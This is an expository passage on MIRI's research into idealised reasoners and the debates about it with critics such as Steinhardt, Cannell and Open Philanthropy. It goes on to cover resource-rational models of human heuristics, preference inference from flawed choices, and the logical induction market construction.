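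One could avoid the difficulty by having a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine seems to be making diamond. The programmers could then manually mark the button's signal in the machine's model. Soares replied that this would not always produce the right behaviour in a machine much more intelligent than its supervisor.

He also argued that testing could not replace this kind of understanding. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator on a circuit board. One of the resulting designs used none of the capacitors that human designers rely on. It used the board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested their method on a simulated board that left out radio waves, they would not have discovered that it could produce such a design.

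### Poe and Shannon

Soares and Yudkowsky both illustrated the method with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another.

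Shannon's exhaustive search of 1950 overcomes Poe's objection because it covers every possible reply. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 47 years later, and its programmers needed further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. But someone who, like Poe, had never thought of searching a tree of moves could not have begun to write such a program.

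Yudkowsky concluded from this in 2013 that someone who cannot describe how to solve a problem even with an infinitely powerful computer is confused about what the problem is, though someone who can may still be decades away from a usable program.

Soares added that Church and Turing worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to apply it to. Soares also cited Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its axioms after centuries in which people had reasoned their way into paradoxes. Engineers now use that theory without trying to build a perfect reasoner. Soares also reported that the founders of the AI company DeepMind had named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis on universal intelligence as one of four signs that the time was right for their project, though this is weak evidence because Legg was one of the founders.

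These cases show that a theory that ignores computational limits can come first and later prove useful. But Soares picked them because they had succeeded, so they don't show how often such theories fail. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian had suspected that designs that ignored computational limits were poor starting points for limited agents.

### Yudkowsky's list of pitfalls

Yudkowsky acknowledged that results about machines with unlimited computing power may not carry over to real ones, and that some mistakes go unnoticed when nobody can run the code. He also described two ways a researcher can seem to solve a problem without making progress.

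One mistake is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. Someone might define the best chess move as the one with the greatest "ideal goodness" and give this quantity a Greek letter. The definition looks precise, but a programmer could write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves and still have no idea how to calculate goodness. AIXI ignores the effects of an agent's actions on its own hardware, and Yudkowsky saw the same mistake in a possible repair, which adds a term to the formula for "the value of all such effects" without saying how to calculate it. His test was whether one could write the whole program for an impossibly large computer, leaving nothing undefined.

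The other mistake is to simplify away the part of the problem that made it hard. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an agent could trust a successor, and assumes that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. This makes the problem easy, but only because the agent no longer has to reason about something it cannot predict. Yudkowsky thought it was a warning sign if a paper was too easy to write, and he advised researchers to identify what the assumption had removed and make it a requirement. In this case, the agent would have to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

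This advice works only if the researcher notices what is missing. Unbounded analysis starts by ignoring limits on computing power, so it is most likely to mislead when those limits are what make the problem hard.

### Logic and self-modification, 2013

When Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft of the tiling paper in 2013, some readers asked why anyone should use mathematical logic to study self-modifying AI. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, doubted that the model would resemble the AI systems people were likely to build. He pointed out that the Chinese economy also improves itself, and that it seemed to be getting better at raising GDP without relying on proofs about its future. Yudkowsky replied that the paper was a first attempt to state a vague problem precisely. He said he would welcome a proof of a comparable result about one economy building another, as a different approach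 to the same question.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, thought that mathematical logic made the issue somewhat less clear. He argued that any program that learns is already modifying itself, and he doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or be able to. He expected people to solve most of the problems MIRI studied while building any advanced AI. He still thought it reasonable for MIRI to pursue its own approach.

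Yudkowsky argued for using proofs because small risks accumulate. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a disaster is practically certain. Proofs do not accumulate risk this way, because anything that follows from true axioms is also true. Sinick replied that the risks might keep shrinking. If they are 1 in 100, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000 and so on, the total stays near 1.1%.

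Steinhardt suggested using a tool from probability theory instead. Benja Fallenstein, who later worked on reflective oracles, illustrated the idea with a civilization that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies out if its share reaches zero. Suppose its strategy ensures that its expected future share is never lower than its current share. If it controls 90% today, its expected share at any later time is at least 90%. Since no share can exceed 100%, the probability that it has survived to that time is also at least 90%.

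Fallenstein objected that this describes what one wants without showing how to get it. Yudkowsky asked where the guarantee for each step would come from, since tests are informative only if future situations resemble the ones tested. Steinhardt answered that restating a problem can be useful. This restatement suggests, for example, that an AI should take a risk only if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks.

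Both sides argued about which mathematics to use, and neither asked how long an AI could spend checking its successor. Later work on tiling dealt with probabilities, but Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the theorems had "a long way to go" before they could provide significant practical guidance.

### Can extra computing power make a problem harder?

Jacob Cannell objected to Soares's essay for a different reason, comparing AI to computer graphics. Graphics engineers combine many approximations, each suited to a particular kind of scene, and judge them by experiment. Cannell suggested that unlimited computing power might make Soares's problem harder. A machine that can predict the distant future has to consider an exponentially growing number of possibilities, and its designers have to define what would be good in all of them. Children instead start with a small model of the world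 and simple desires, and extend both as they grow.

Soares replied that extra computing power would at worst be no help, since "you can always just… not use it". He was not looking for exact solutions, he added, and approximations also benefit from theory. His example was the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Their programmers could have said that nothing more principled was possible, but Judea Pearl and others then showed how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities. Cannell answered that those networks had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-built systems for vision and speech recognition lasted until neural networks replaced them.

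Another reader agreed that extra computing power could not make the problem harder, but thought that assuming it could lead researchers to ask the wrong question. A machine with unlimited power can replace all its beliefs with one perfectly detailed model, and must then find the carbon atoms in that model. A limited machine would instead switch between rough and detailed models, depending on how much precision was worth the time, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it had already expressed in rougher terms. Its designers would therefore have to ensure that "carbon atom" meant the same thing in all of its models. This reader expected AI developers to solve that problem anyway, because any capable system would need a solution.

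Eli Sennesh blamed some of the paradoxes in MIRI's work on the assumption of unlimited resources. If two agents can each compute without limit, neither can fully predict the other, since each would have to be more powerful than the other. He proposed starting with finite resources and treating infinity as a limit. Researchers might then be able to prove how an agent's safety changes as its resources grow, for instance that it becomes more cautious at a known rate as its model of the world gets larger.

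Sennesh was partly right. Demski and Garrabrant later made a similar criticism of AIXI, which has to be larger than its environment and made of "a more powerful sort of stuff". A real agent is smaller than its environment, so assuming unlimited computing power changes the modeled world as well as the agent. But self-reference remains under finite limits, as Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows. Limits do change which agents can predict which others, because an agent with enough extra time can simulate a weaker one without contradiction.

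### Open Philanthropy's assessment, 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reviewed five of MIRI's recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about their own reasoning. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Daniel Dewey, a program officer, also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda.

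Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems, so this condition has become more important.

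Open Philanthropy acknowledged some weaknesses in the assessment. It called its judgment of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The selection favoured newer staff. No outside reviewer saw the logical induction result, which MIRI considered its best, because MIRI had not yet written it up.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, answered the reviewers point by point. One reviewer had objected that going through all possible proofs takes exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He argued that the existing ideals of reasoning were uncomputable, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress.

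Another reviewer cared more about whether a particular system behaves reasonably than about what it does in the limit. One of MIRI's papers guaranteed that a reasoner's probabilities would eventually be good. The reviewer pointed out that such a reasoner could be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The guarantee does not protect an agent that has to act before making that correction. Soares agreed that research on particular systems was worthwhile, but thought that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it.

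A third criticism was that real AI systems will reason by rules of thumb, so obstacles to formal proof may not affect them. Soares answered that a rule of thumb that approximates something that doesn't work probably won't work well either. But he agreed with a reviewer that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the problems of self-trust found in logical systems, conceding much of what Steinhardt had argued in 2013. He thought the main disagreements were about how hard it would be to align powerful AI without understanding how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

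Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but instead gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. The grant was partly a hedge in case work like MIRI's turned out to be valuable, since few other funders would support it. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years.

### Dewey's critique, 2017

Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his own doubts about highly reliable agent design in 2017. This was MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that sought a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and decide. Dewey thought that if this work reached maturity and people did little other research on alignment, there was about a 20% chance it would significantly help people build aligned AI. Allowing for other research, he lowered the figure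 to about 10%.

Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Solomonoff induction and AIXI were the best candidates, but they didn't seem applicable to real systems, although two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. One might in theory describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but he doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network could fail.

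Dewey also thought it would be better to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an approach that drew on Christiano's ideas. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people would endorse. A rough understanding of human values, rather than a perfect one, would be enough for the system to recognize that people do not want it to kill them. Dewey admitted that these arguments were loose and that researchers had done little work on the approach. He still supported funding part of MIRI's research, since others were likely to neglect it.

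Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because AI researchers already used its main ingredients, a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through possible plans. He cited Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl as better examples of useful theory. To show how much an early design mistake can matter, he also pointed to the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which seemed minor but was still causing security flaws decades later.

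Pearl is an awkward example for Soares, because networks of probabilities are useful partly because they save computation. A year earlier, Soares had named a standard algorithm for such networks as the kind of practical work that MIRI was not trying to do.

### Who gets the extra computing power

The defence of unbounded analysis depends on the inference that if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. This inference holds in some cases and fails in others, depending on who receives the extra power, but neither side in these exchanges sorted problems that way.

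A problem that can be solved with limited computing power can also be solved with unlimited power if the extra power goes only to the solver and the problem stays the same. A program that works within some computing budget also works on a larger computer, which can leave its extra capacity idle, as Soares said. The rules of chess do not depend on the player's computer, and neither does the definition of diamond. If someone built a limited machine that reliably made diamond, its program would also solve the problem on the Jupiter-sized computer.

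There can be no practical solution without a solution in principle, but this does not show that researchers should look for the unlimited version first. The limited machine might be easier to design, as Cannell suspected, and it would solve both versions.

The inference fails when a problem is defined by someone's limits, as in public-key cryptography, an example that neither side raised. Anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message, but only the owner of the matching private key can feasibly decrypt it. In a toy version of RSA, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. To encrypt a number below 33, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, so 4 becomes 64, which leaves 31. An eavesdropper who sees 31 can encrypt every number from 0 to 32 and find that only 4 gives 31.

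With a real key of 2,048 bits, the eavesdropper would have about 10⁶¹⁶ numbers to try. That makes no difference to someone with unlimited computing power, and neither does adding random digits to the message, because the eavesdropper can try all of those too. The same attack breaks every public-key system that lets the owner decrypt messages reliably, whatever computers the sender and owner have. People still use these systems every day against eavesdroppers with limited time. The systems' security rests on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, but if those assumptions are true, public-key encryption has a practical solution even though it has none when the eavesdropper's computing power is unlimited.

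A researcher who assumed everyone had unlimited computing power would have concluded that strangers cannot exchange secrets over a public channel. Shannon proved in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires the sender and receiver to share in advance a secret key at least as long as the message. The researcher's conclusion is correct for unlimited eavesdroppers, but a researcher could not have learned from it that public-key cryptography is possible. Soares's reply does not help here, because a sender who leaves a computer idle cannot make the eavesdropper do the same. Similarly, in Neyman's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative equilibrium exists only while the players' memories are limited.

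One could follow Yudkowsky's advice and put the missing limit back as a requirement. For public-key cryptography, this means stating how much work each person can do. The time needed to encrypt and decrypt grows polynomially with the length of the key, while the time needed for the best known attacks grows much faster than any polynomial. A longer key can therefore protect the sender even from an eavesdropper with a million times the sender's computing power. Giving the eavesdropper a stronger oracle than the sender would not capture this, because an oracle strong enough to find the private key breaks the system however long the key is.

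Logical uncertainty also depends on a limit, in this case the limit on the reasoner's own computing power. A reasoner that has no time to calculate a very distant digit of π, and knows no pattern in the digits, should assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being 5. Assuming unlimited computing power removes the uncertainty that a theory is supposed to explain, though it does not make the problem unsolvable.

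Soares recognised this, and MIRI studied reasoners that have not yet worked out every consequence of their beliefs. MIRI's algorithms could still take doubly exponential time to produce a probability, but at any moment there were facts they had not yet derived.

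## Resource-rational analysis, 2010 to 2026

People also have to make decisions before working out everything that follows from what they know, so psychologists can test a theory of limited reasoning on them. From about 2010, computer scientists and psychologists built models that account for the time and effort thinking takes, and compared the predictions with what people do.

### Games with a charge for computing

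In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) set out a version of game theory in which computation reduces a player's payoff. They had first presented it at a conference in 2010. In one of their examples, a player sees a long odd number and may say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Ordinary game theory doesn't deduct anything for computation, so the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is. But for a long enough number, the computing would cost more than the extra dollar, and most people would probably decline.

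In these games each player chooses a program. The payoff depends on the outcome and on the program's complexity, which can mean its running time, memory use, length or use of random numbers.

Penalising players for computation can remove a game's equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose we subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the penalty and has a smaller penalty, so neither player will randomise. But if both make fixed moves, at least one could win by changing moves, so there is no equilibrium.

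The same thing happens if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and the rest are not. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can only produce probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it cannot produce a probability of exactly one third. Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the players have finitely many deterministic programs and inputs.

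A penalty for using memory can also create an equilibrium. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, N. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. Each program receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires the program to count rounds. If each round is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, that gain is worth 2 × 0.9ᴺ, or about 0.7 for ten rounds and 0.00005 for a hundred. In a long enough game, even a tiny penalty for memory therefore exceeds the gain from counting, and two players who both use tit-for-tat are in equilibrium.

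Neyman had already shown that limits on memory can support cooperation. But the equilibria in his theorem need large automata, because the players have to remember a series of random moves, so Halpern and Pass doubted that his result explains why people cooperate. They suggested testing their own explanation by showing players a counter of the remaining rounds, which should change how people play if keeping count is what takes effort. They note that competitive swimmers already use counters to keep track of their laps.

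Studies of professional tennis matches have found that players switch the side they serve to more often than they would if they chose at random. Halpern and Pass explain this by the limits of both players. The server's sequence need not be truly random, as long as the receiver cannot predict it with the effort they are willing to make. They prove this for a simplified game in which the server expands a few random bits into a long sequence. The receiver could guess slightly better than chance, but the gain would not justify the effort. As in public-key cryptography, the weaker method works only because the opponent is limited too.

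In all these games, running a program reduces a player's utility, but finding the best program does not. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know the best program, from experience or analysis.

### The best algorithm a mind can run

Psychologists had a different reason to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Since the 1970s, experiments had found many systematic errors in how people judge probabilities and make choices. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed these errors to heuristics, which are quick but fallible rules of thumb. Researchers have since proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

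In 2015 Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman proposed deriving the heuristics instead. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the method in full. They took over bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's standard of the best program for a given machine, and applied it to the brain. The resource-rational heuristic for a situation is

argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] ), over all heuristics h that the brain can execute.

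Here u is the value of the decision or judgment that h produces, and E is the expected value. The cost is what the person could otherwise have done with the same time and mental effort, so it is higher for someone with other urgent things to think about. Another version of the formula averages over what the person has been able to learn about the world, since people can't adapt their habits to facts they had no chance to discover.

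A resource-rational analysis has five steps. It can be applied, for example, to a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport.

1. Define the problem and its ideal solution. The driver wants the faster route, and the ideal is to weigh every possible pattern of traffic by its probability.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use, with their costs. Perhaps the driver imagines a few patterns of traffic, and each takes some time to imagine.
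3. Find the algorithm in this class that best trades accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the description of the problem or of the mind and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

### One and done

The example of the driver comes from *One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which works out how many patterns of traffic are worth imagining. Suppose that, given everything the driver knows, the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. The driver cannot calculate this number but can imagine possible mornings, each of which is a sample in which the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. The driver takes k samples and chooses the route that is faster in most of them.

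With one sample, the driver takes the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel 30% of the time. The choice is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Three samples raise this to 0.614 and five to 0.635. No number of samples can raise it above 0.7, because the bridge is the slower route 30% of the time.

Taking more samples makes each decision better but leaves time for fewer decisions. The table shows the number of right choices in 1,000 seconds when carrying out a choice takes 5, 10 or 100 seconds, assuming that each sample takes one second and that the only penalty for a wrong choice is the time it took.

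| Samples | Accuracy | Acting takes 5 s | Acting takes 10 s | Acting takes 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.500 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 96.7 | 52.7 | 5.74 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 76.7 | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 63.5 | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 54.1 | 38.2 | 6.07 |

If acting takes 5 seconds, thinking is not worthwhile. At 10 seconds one sample is best, and at 100 seconds seven are best, though barely better than five.

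A real driver doesn't know in advance how lopsided the odds are, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1. On average, a guess is right 50% of the time, a choice based on one sample 67%, and a perfectly informed choice 75%. The first sample supplies two thirds of the possible improvement. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They also tried rules that let the driver stop sampling once the samples agree, and these needed about as few samples.

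This helps explain an odd pattern in experiments. In one, people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. Their average answers closely matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But each person's answers looked as if they had picked one or a few rules and stuck to them, and more people seemed to pick the more probable rules. On Vul and colleagues' account, a sensible reasoner with little time would behave this way, though some psychologists took the pattern as evidence against the idea that people reason with probabilities.

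The account also implies that people should take more samples when more is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths report that people choose the more promising option more consistently as the money at stake rises, though this matches only the direction of the predicted effect.

### Anchors and bets

When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay too close to the number they started from. Psychologists call this anchoring and have usually considered it irrational. On the resource-rational account, people improve a first guess by small adjustments and stop when another adjustment is no longer worth the time.

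Suppose a person's first guess is off by 40, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the penalty is one point per unit of error. The first four adjustments save 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If the time an adjustment takes is worth 4 points, the person should make three and accept an error of 5. If it is worth 8, the person should stop after two, with an error of 10. Doubling the penalty for errors would make the third adjustment worthwhile again.

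Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this reasoning in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2017). Their estimation task controlled what people knew and varied the cost of time and the cost of errors separately. People could spend as long as they liked on each estimate. If anchoring comes from a sensible use of time, people should adjust less when the cost of time rises relative to the cost of errors. Lieder and colleagues concluded that anchoring might be a sign of the rational use of limited time. Because the experimenters set the costs themselves, they could not choose costs afterwards to fit the answers.

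The mechanism is still open to dispute. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from an anchor in one direction. This is a bigger problem for the traditional view, in which people move steadily toward the answer, than for Lieder's model, in which each adjustment is a random proposal that the person may accept or reject, so some steps can lead back toward the anchor. *Pause before action* applies the same model to a visual choice, judging whether more than half of the squares in a grid are black. In its simulations, people begin with an estimate near one half and adjust it. The paper recommends a short wait before choosing as an easy way to decide better.

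Choices between bets provide stronger evidence. In one experiment described by Lieder and Griffiths, people see several bets whose payoffs are hidden, and click to reveal them one at a time. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive the best strategy for such problems. When the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the best strategy is to look only at each bet's payoff for that outcome and take the first bet whose payoff is high enough. No psychologist had described this strategy before, and in a follow-up experiment, people used it for just those problems. The strategy resembles Simon's satisficing, but the analysis also determines the aspiration level, which Russell and Subramanian had found no general way to set.

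People are not always resource-rational. In studies of planning, they achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, and agreed with the best strategy on about 55% of their steps. When they judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than would maximise their reward, although psychologists had often said that people decide too quickly.

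### Who finds the best algorithm?

Vul and colleagues assume that people can draw samples from the right probabilities, and that each sample takes a fixed amount of time. Drawing those samples may be the hard part. Just six variables have more than 3 million possible patterns of cause and effect, and the number grows exponentially as variables are added. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that exact reasoning with probabilities is intractable for problems like these, and that even adequate approximation is intractable. Searching for the best heuristic among all those a brain could run may also be intractable.

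Lieder and Griffiths answer that nobody has to solve this second problem while making a decision, because people use good heuristics that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found for most of the situations they meet. Russell and Subramanian ended the regress of reasoning about reasoning in the same way, but with a designer in the role that Lieder and Griffiths give to evolution.

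The reply means that individuals need not solve the problem themselves, but evolution and learning are also limited searches. If the problem is intractable, we cannot in general expect them to have found the best solution either. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and write that people's heuristics should not be expected to be perfectly resource-rational. The theory then predicts that people are near the optimum for familiar problems, but not how near.

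Van Rooij had earlier suggested a more constructive use of complexity theory, which Szymanik and Verbrugge explain in *Tractability and the computational mind* (2018). Under this proposal, the running time of a mental ability may grow exponentially, but only in some feature of the problem that stays small in practice. This is an alternative to the common proposal that people can only have mental abilities that take polynomial time, which seems too strict because people manage some instances of NP-hard problems.

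For example, someone can check whether a logical formula can be true by trying every combination of truth values for its variables. This takes about n × 2ᵏ steps for a formula of length n with k variables. At length 1,000, a formula with 3 variables takes about 8,000 steps, which is tedious but possible, while one with 30 variables takes about a trillion. A psychologist who proposes that people use such a procedure should therefore say which feature of the problem stays small, and can then test whether people fail when it grows.

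### Costs that fit anything

Halpern and Pass raised another objection to their own framework. Any strategy that a program can carry out becomes a player's best choice, whatever the other players do, if the penalty for running every other strategy is large enough. Someone who can choose the penalties freely can therefore explain any behaviour.

They reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be inferior, because changing takes effort. This is true, but it doesn't justify assuming such effort in a particular case just because an explanation depends on it.

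Costs are much more convincing if researchers measure them separately, keep them the same across tasks, or vary them deliberately, as in the anchoring experiment. The main danger is in the last step of a resource-rational analysis, which encourages researchers to revise their assumptions about the mind whenever the predictions fail. Lieder and Griffiths allow researchers to stop while people still differ substantially from the model, provided the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to describe the mind's limits from the available evidence. An analysis can therefore conclude that people are not making the best use of their resources, although researchers may disagree about what counts as a reasonable attempt. Lieder and Griffiths call the approach a "methodological device" for turning assumptions into precise models, and do not offer it as a new standard for judging people.

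### Inferring goals from imperfect choices

This work is most clearly useful to alignment research for learning what people want, a problem included in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. The usual method assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors, but many errors are systematic. If errors are assumed to be random, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit appears to want to smoke.

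Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote programs that choose as a person with certain flaws would, then used them to infer preferences, beliefs and flaws together from choices. The flaws include false beliefs, such as believing that a closed restaurant is open, and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + d), or a similar fraction, of its full value.

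Suppose Alice values a vegetarian meal at 10 and a donut at 6, and discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. She starts 5 steps from the café and 3 steps from a donut shop on the way. From there the meal is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the donut 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the donut shop, the donut is worth its full 6 and the meal, 2 steps away, only about 3.3, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

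Evans and colleagues gave their program three walks by an imaginary person, who ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that allowed only random error inferred that the person preferred donuts, while their program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% said the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this shows that many people don't just count visits, but not that most would choose the café. Nobody knows what an imaginary person really wants, so the experiment compares the program's answer with other people's opinions.

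The same method would work with a program for a person who thinks only briefly, although neither of these flaws comes from limits on computation. A commuter might take the bridge on 70% of days. An observer who assumes full deliberation with random errors might conclude that the commuter hardly minds delays. But if the commuter relies on a single sample each morning, the same record fits someone who always wants the faster route and would welcome an assistant that recommended the bridge every day.

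Different combinations of goals and flaws can produce the same choices. Beth may have taken her detour to avoid temptation, or to reach a noodle shop she wrongly thought was open. People gave both explanations when Evans and colleagues asked them to explain such a walk. To tell such explanations apart, an observer needs some independent knowledge of how the person thinks, which resource-rational analysis tries to provide.

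*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that a person's priorities are easier to identify from decisions made under uncertainty. In the paper, an observer sees a series of yes-or-no decisions by someone who is unsure of the facts, and infers how that person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the doctor is indifferent between a 20% risk of missing the disease and an 80% risk of treating someone needlessly, so the doctor must consider a missed case four times as bad as needless treatment. If every diagnosis were obvious, doctors with different priorities would make identical decisions, and an observer could not tell them apart. The paper also proves that uncertain decisions can reveal these priorities exactly even when the person does not decide optimally.

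### Machines of unknown design

Resource-rational analysis begins with a list of the operations a mind can perform and the resources each one uses. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much people can hold in memory and how long they take to decide, and these limits change little from one study to the next. Someone predicting the behaviour of an AI system that nobody has built yet has no such list.

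In the driver's problem, as the time needed to act rises from 5 to 10 to 100 times the time needed for a sample, the best strategy changes from guessing to taking one sample to taking seven. A machine that could draw a million samples before the car moved would have no reason to limit its sampling. The formula is the same in each case, but it gives no prediction until someone specifies these times. A developer can also change them by adding processors, whereas Lieder and Griffiths treat a brain's limits as fixed for the purpose of the analysis.

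Their reply about evolution is also weaker for machines. Training may find good heuristics for the tasks a system practises, but alignment researchers are often most concerned about situations it has never met. The method also relies on comparing predictions with observed behaviour and revising the model, which happens too late if the aim is to prevent the first serious mistake. The case for the method is stronger when the limited reasoner is the human whose goals the machine has to learn, because designers can study people's limits before they build the machine.

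## Reasoning about unproved mathematics in limited time, 2016 to 2026

A driver can be unsure about traffic, and a reasoner with limited time can be unsure about mathematics in the same way, but standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument gives every theorem probability 1. Philosophers call this assumption of certainty about every theorem logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of the problem to I. J. Good in 1950.

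One early repair lets the reasoner ignore an implication until someone has proved it. This removes the contradiction but doesn't settle what the reasoner should believe before then. A reasoner could give every statement probability 0 and change it to 1 on seeing a proof. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but its probabilities would be useless for judging statements not yet proved.

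### Beliefs as prices

Defenders of standard probability theory argue that someone who breaks its rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated more digits of π than the reasoner has can also win every time, so only an omniscient reasoner is safe from all bookmakers. Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI required their reasoner to be safe only from bookmakers with limited computing time.

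The reasoner publishes a price for every mathematical statement each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A theorem prover slowly extends a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most n symbols. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the published prices, and on day n each can run for time polynomial in n.

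Whether a trader is beating the market depends on the value of its cash and shares under each way of labelling statements true or false that simple logic and the list do not yet rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

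Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then and gains 50 cents every day afterwards. A trader can also profit without knowing which of two statements is true. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody can ever prove either statement alone.

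Some statements are about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random in borderline cases.

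### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. On day n it runs the first n programs within their limits, treating each program as a trader and any valid output as its order. It reduces a trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget under any labelling still possible. Profits add to the amount a trader can stake. The algorithm then combines the orders into those of one large firm, giving trader k with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b).

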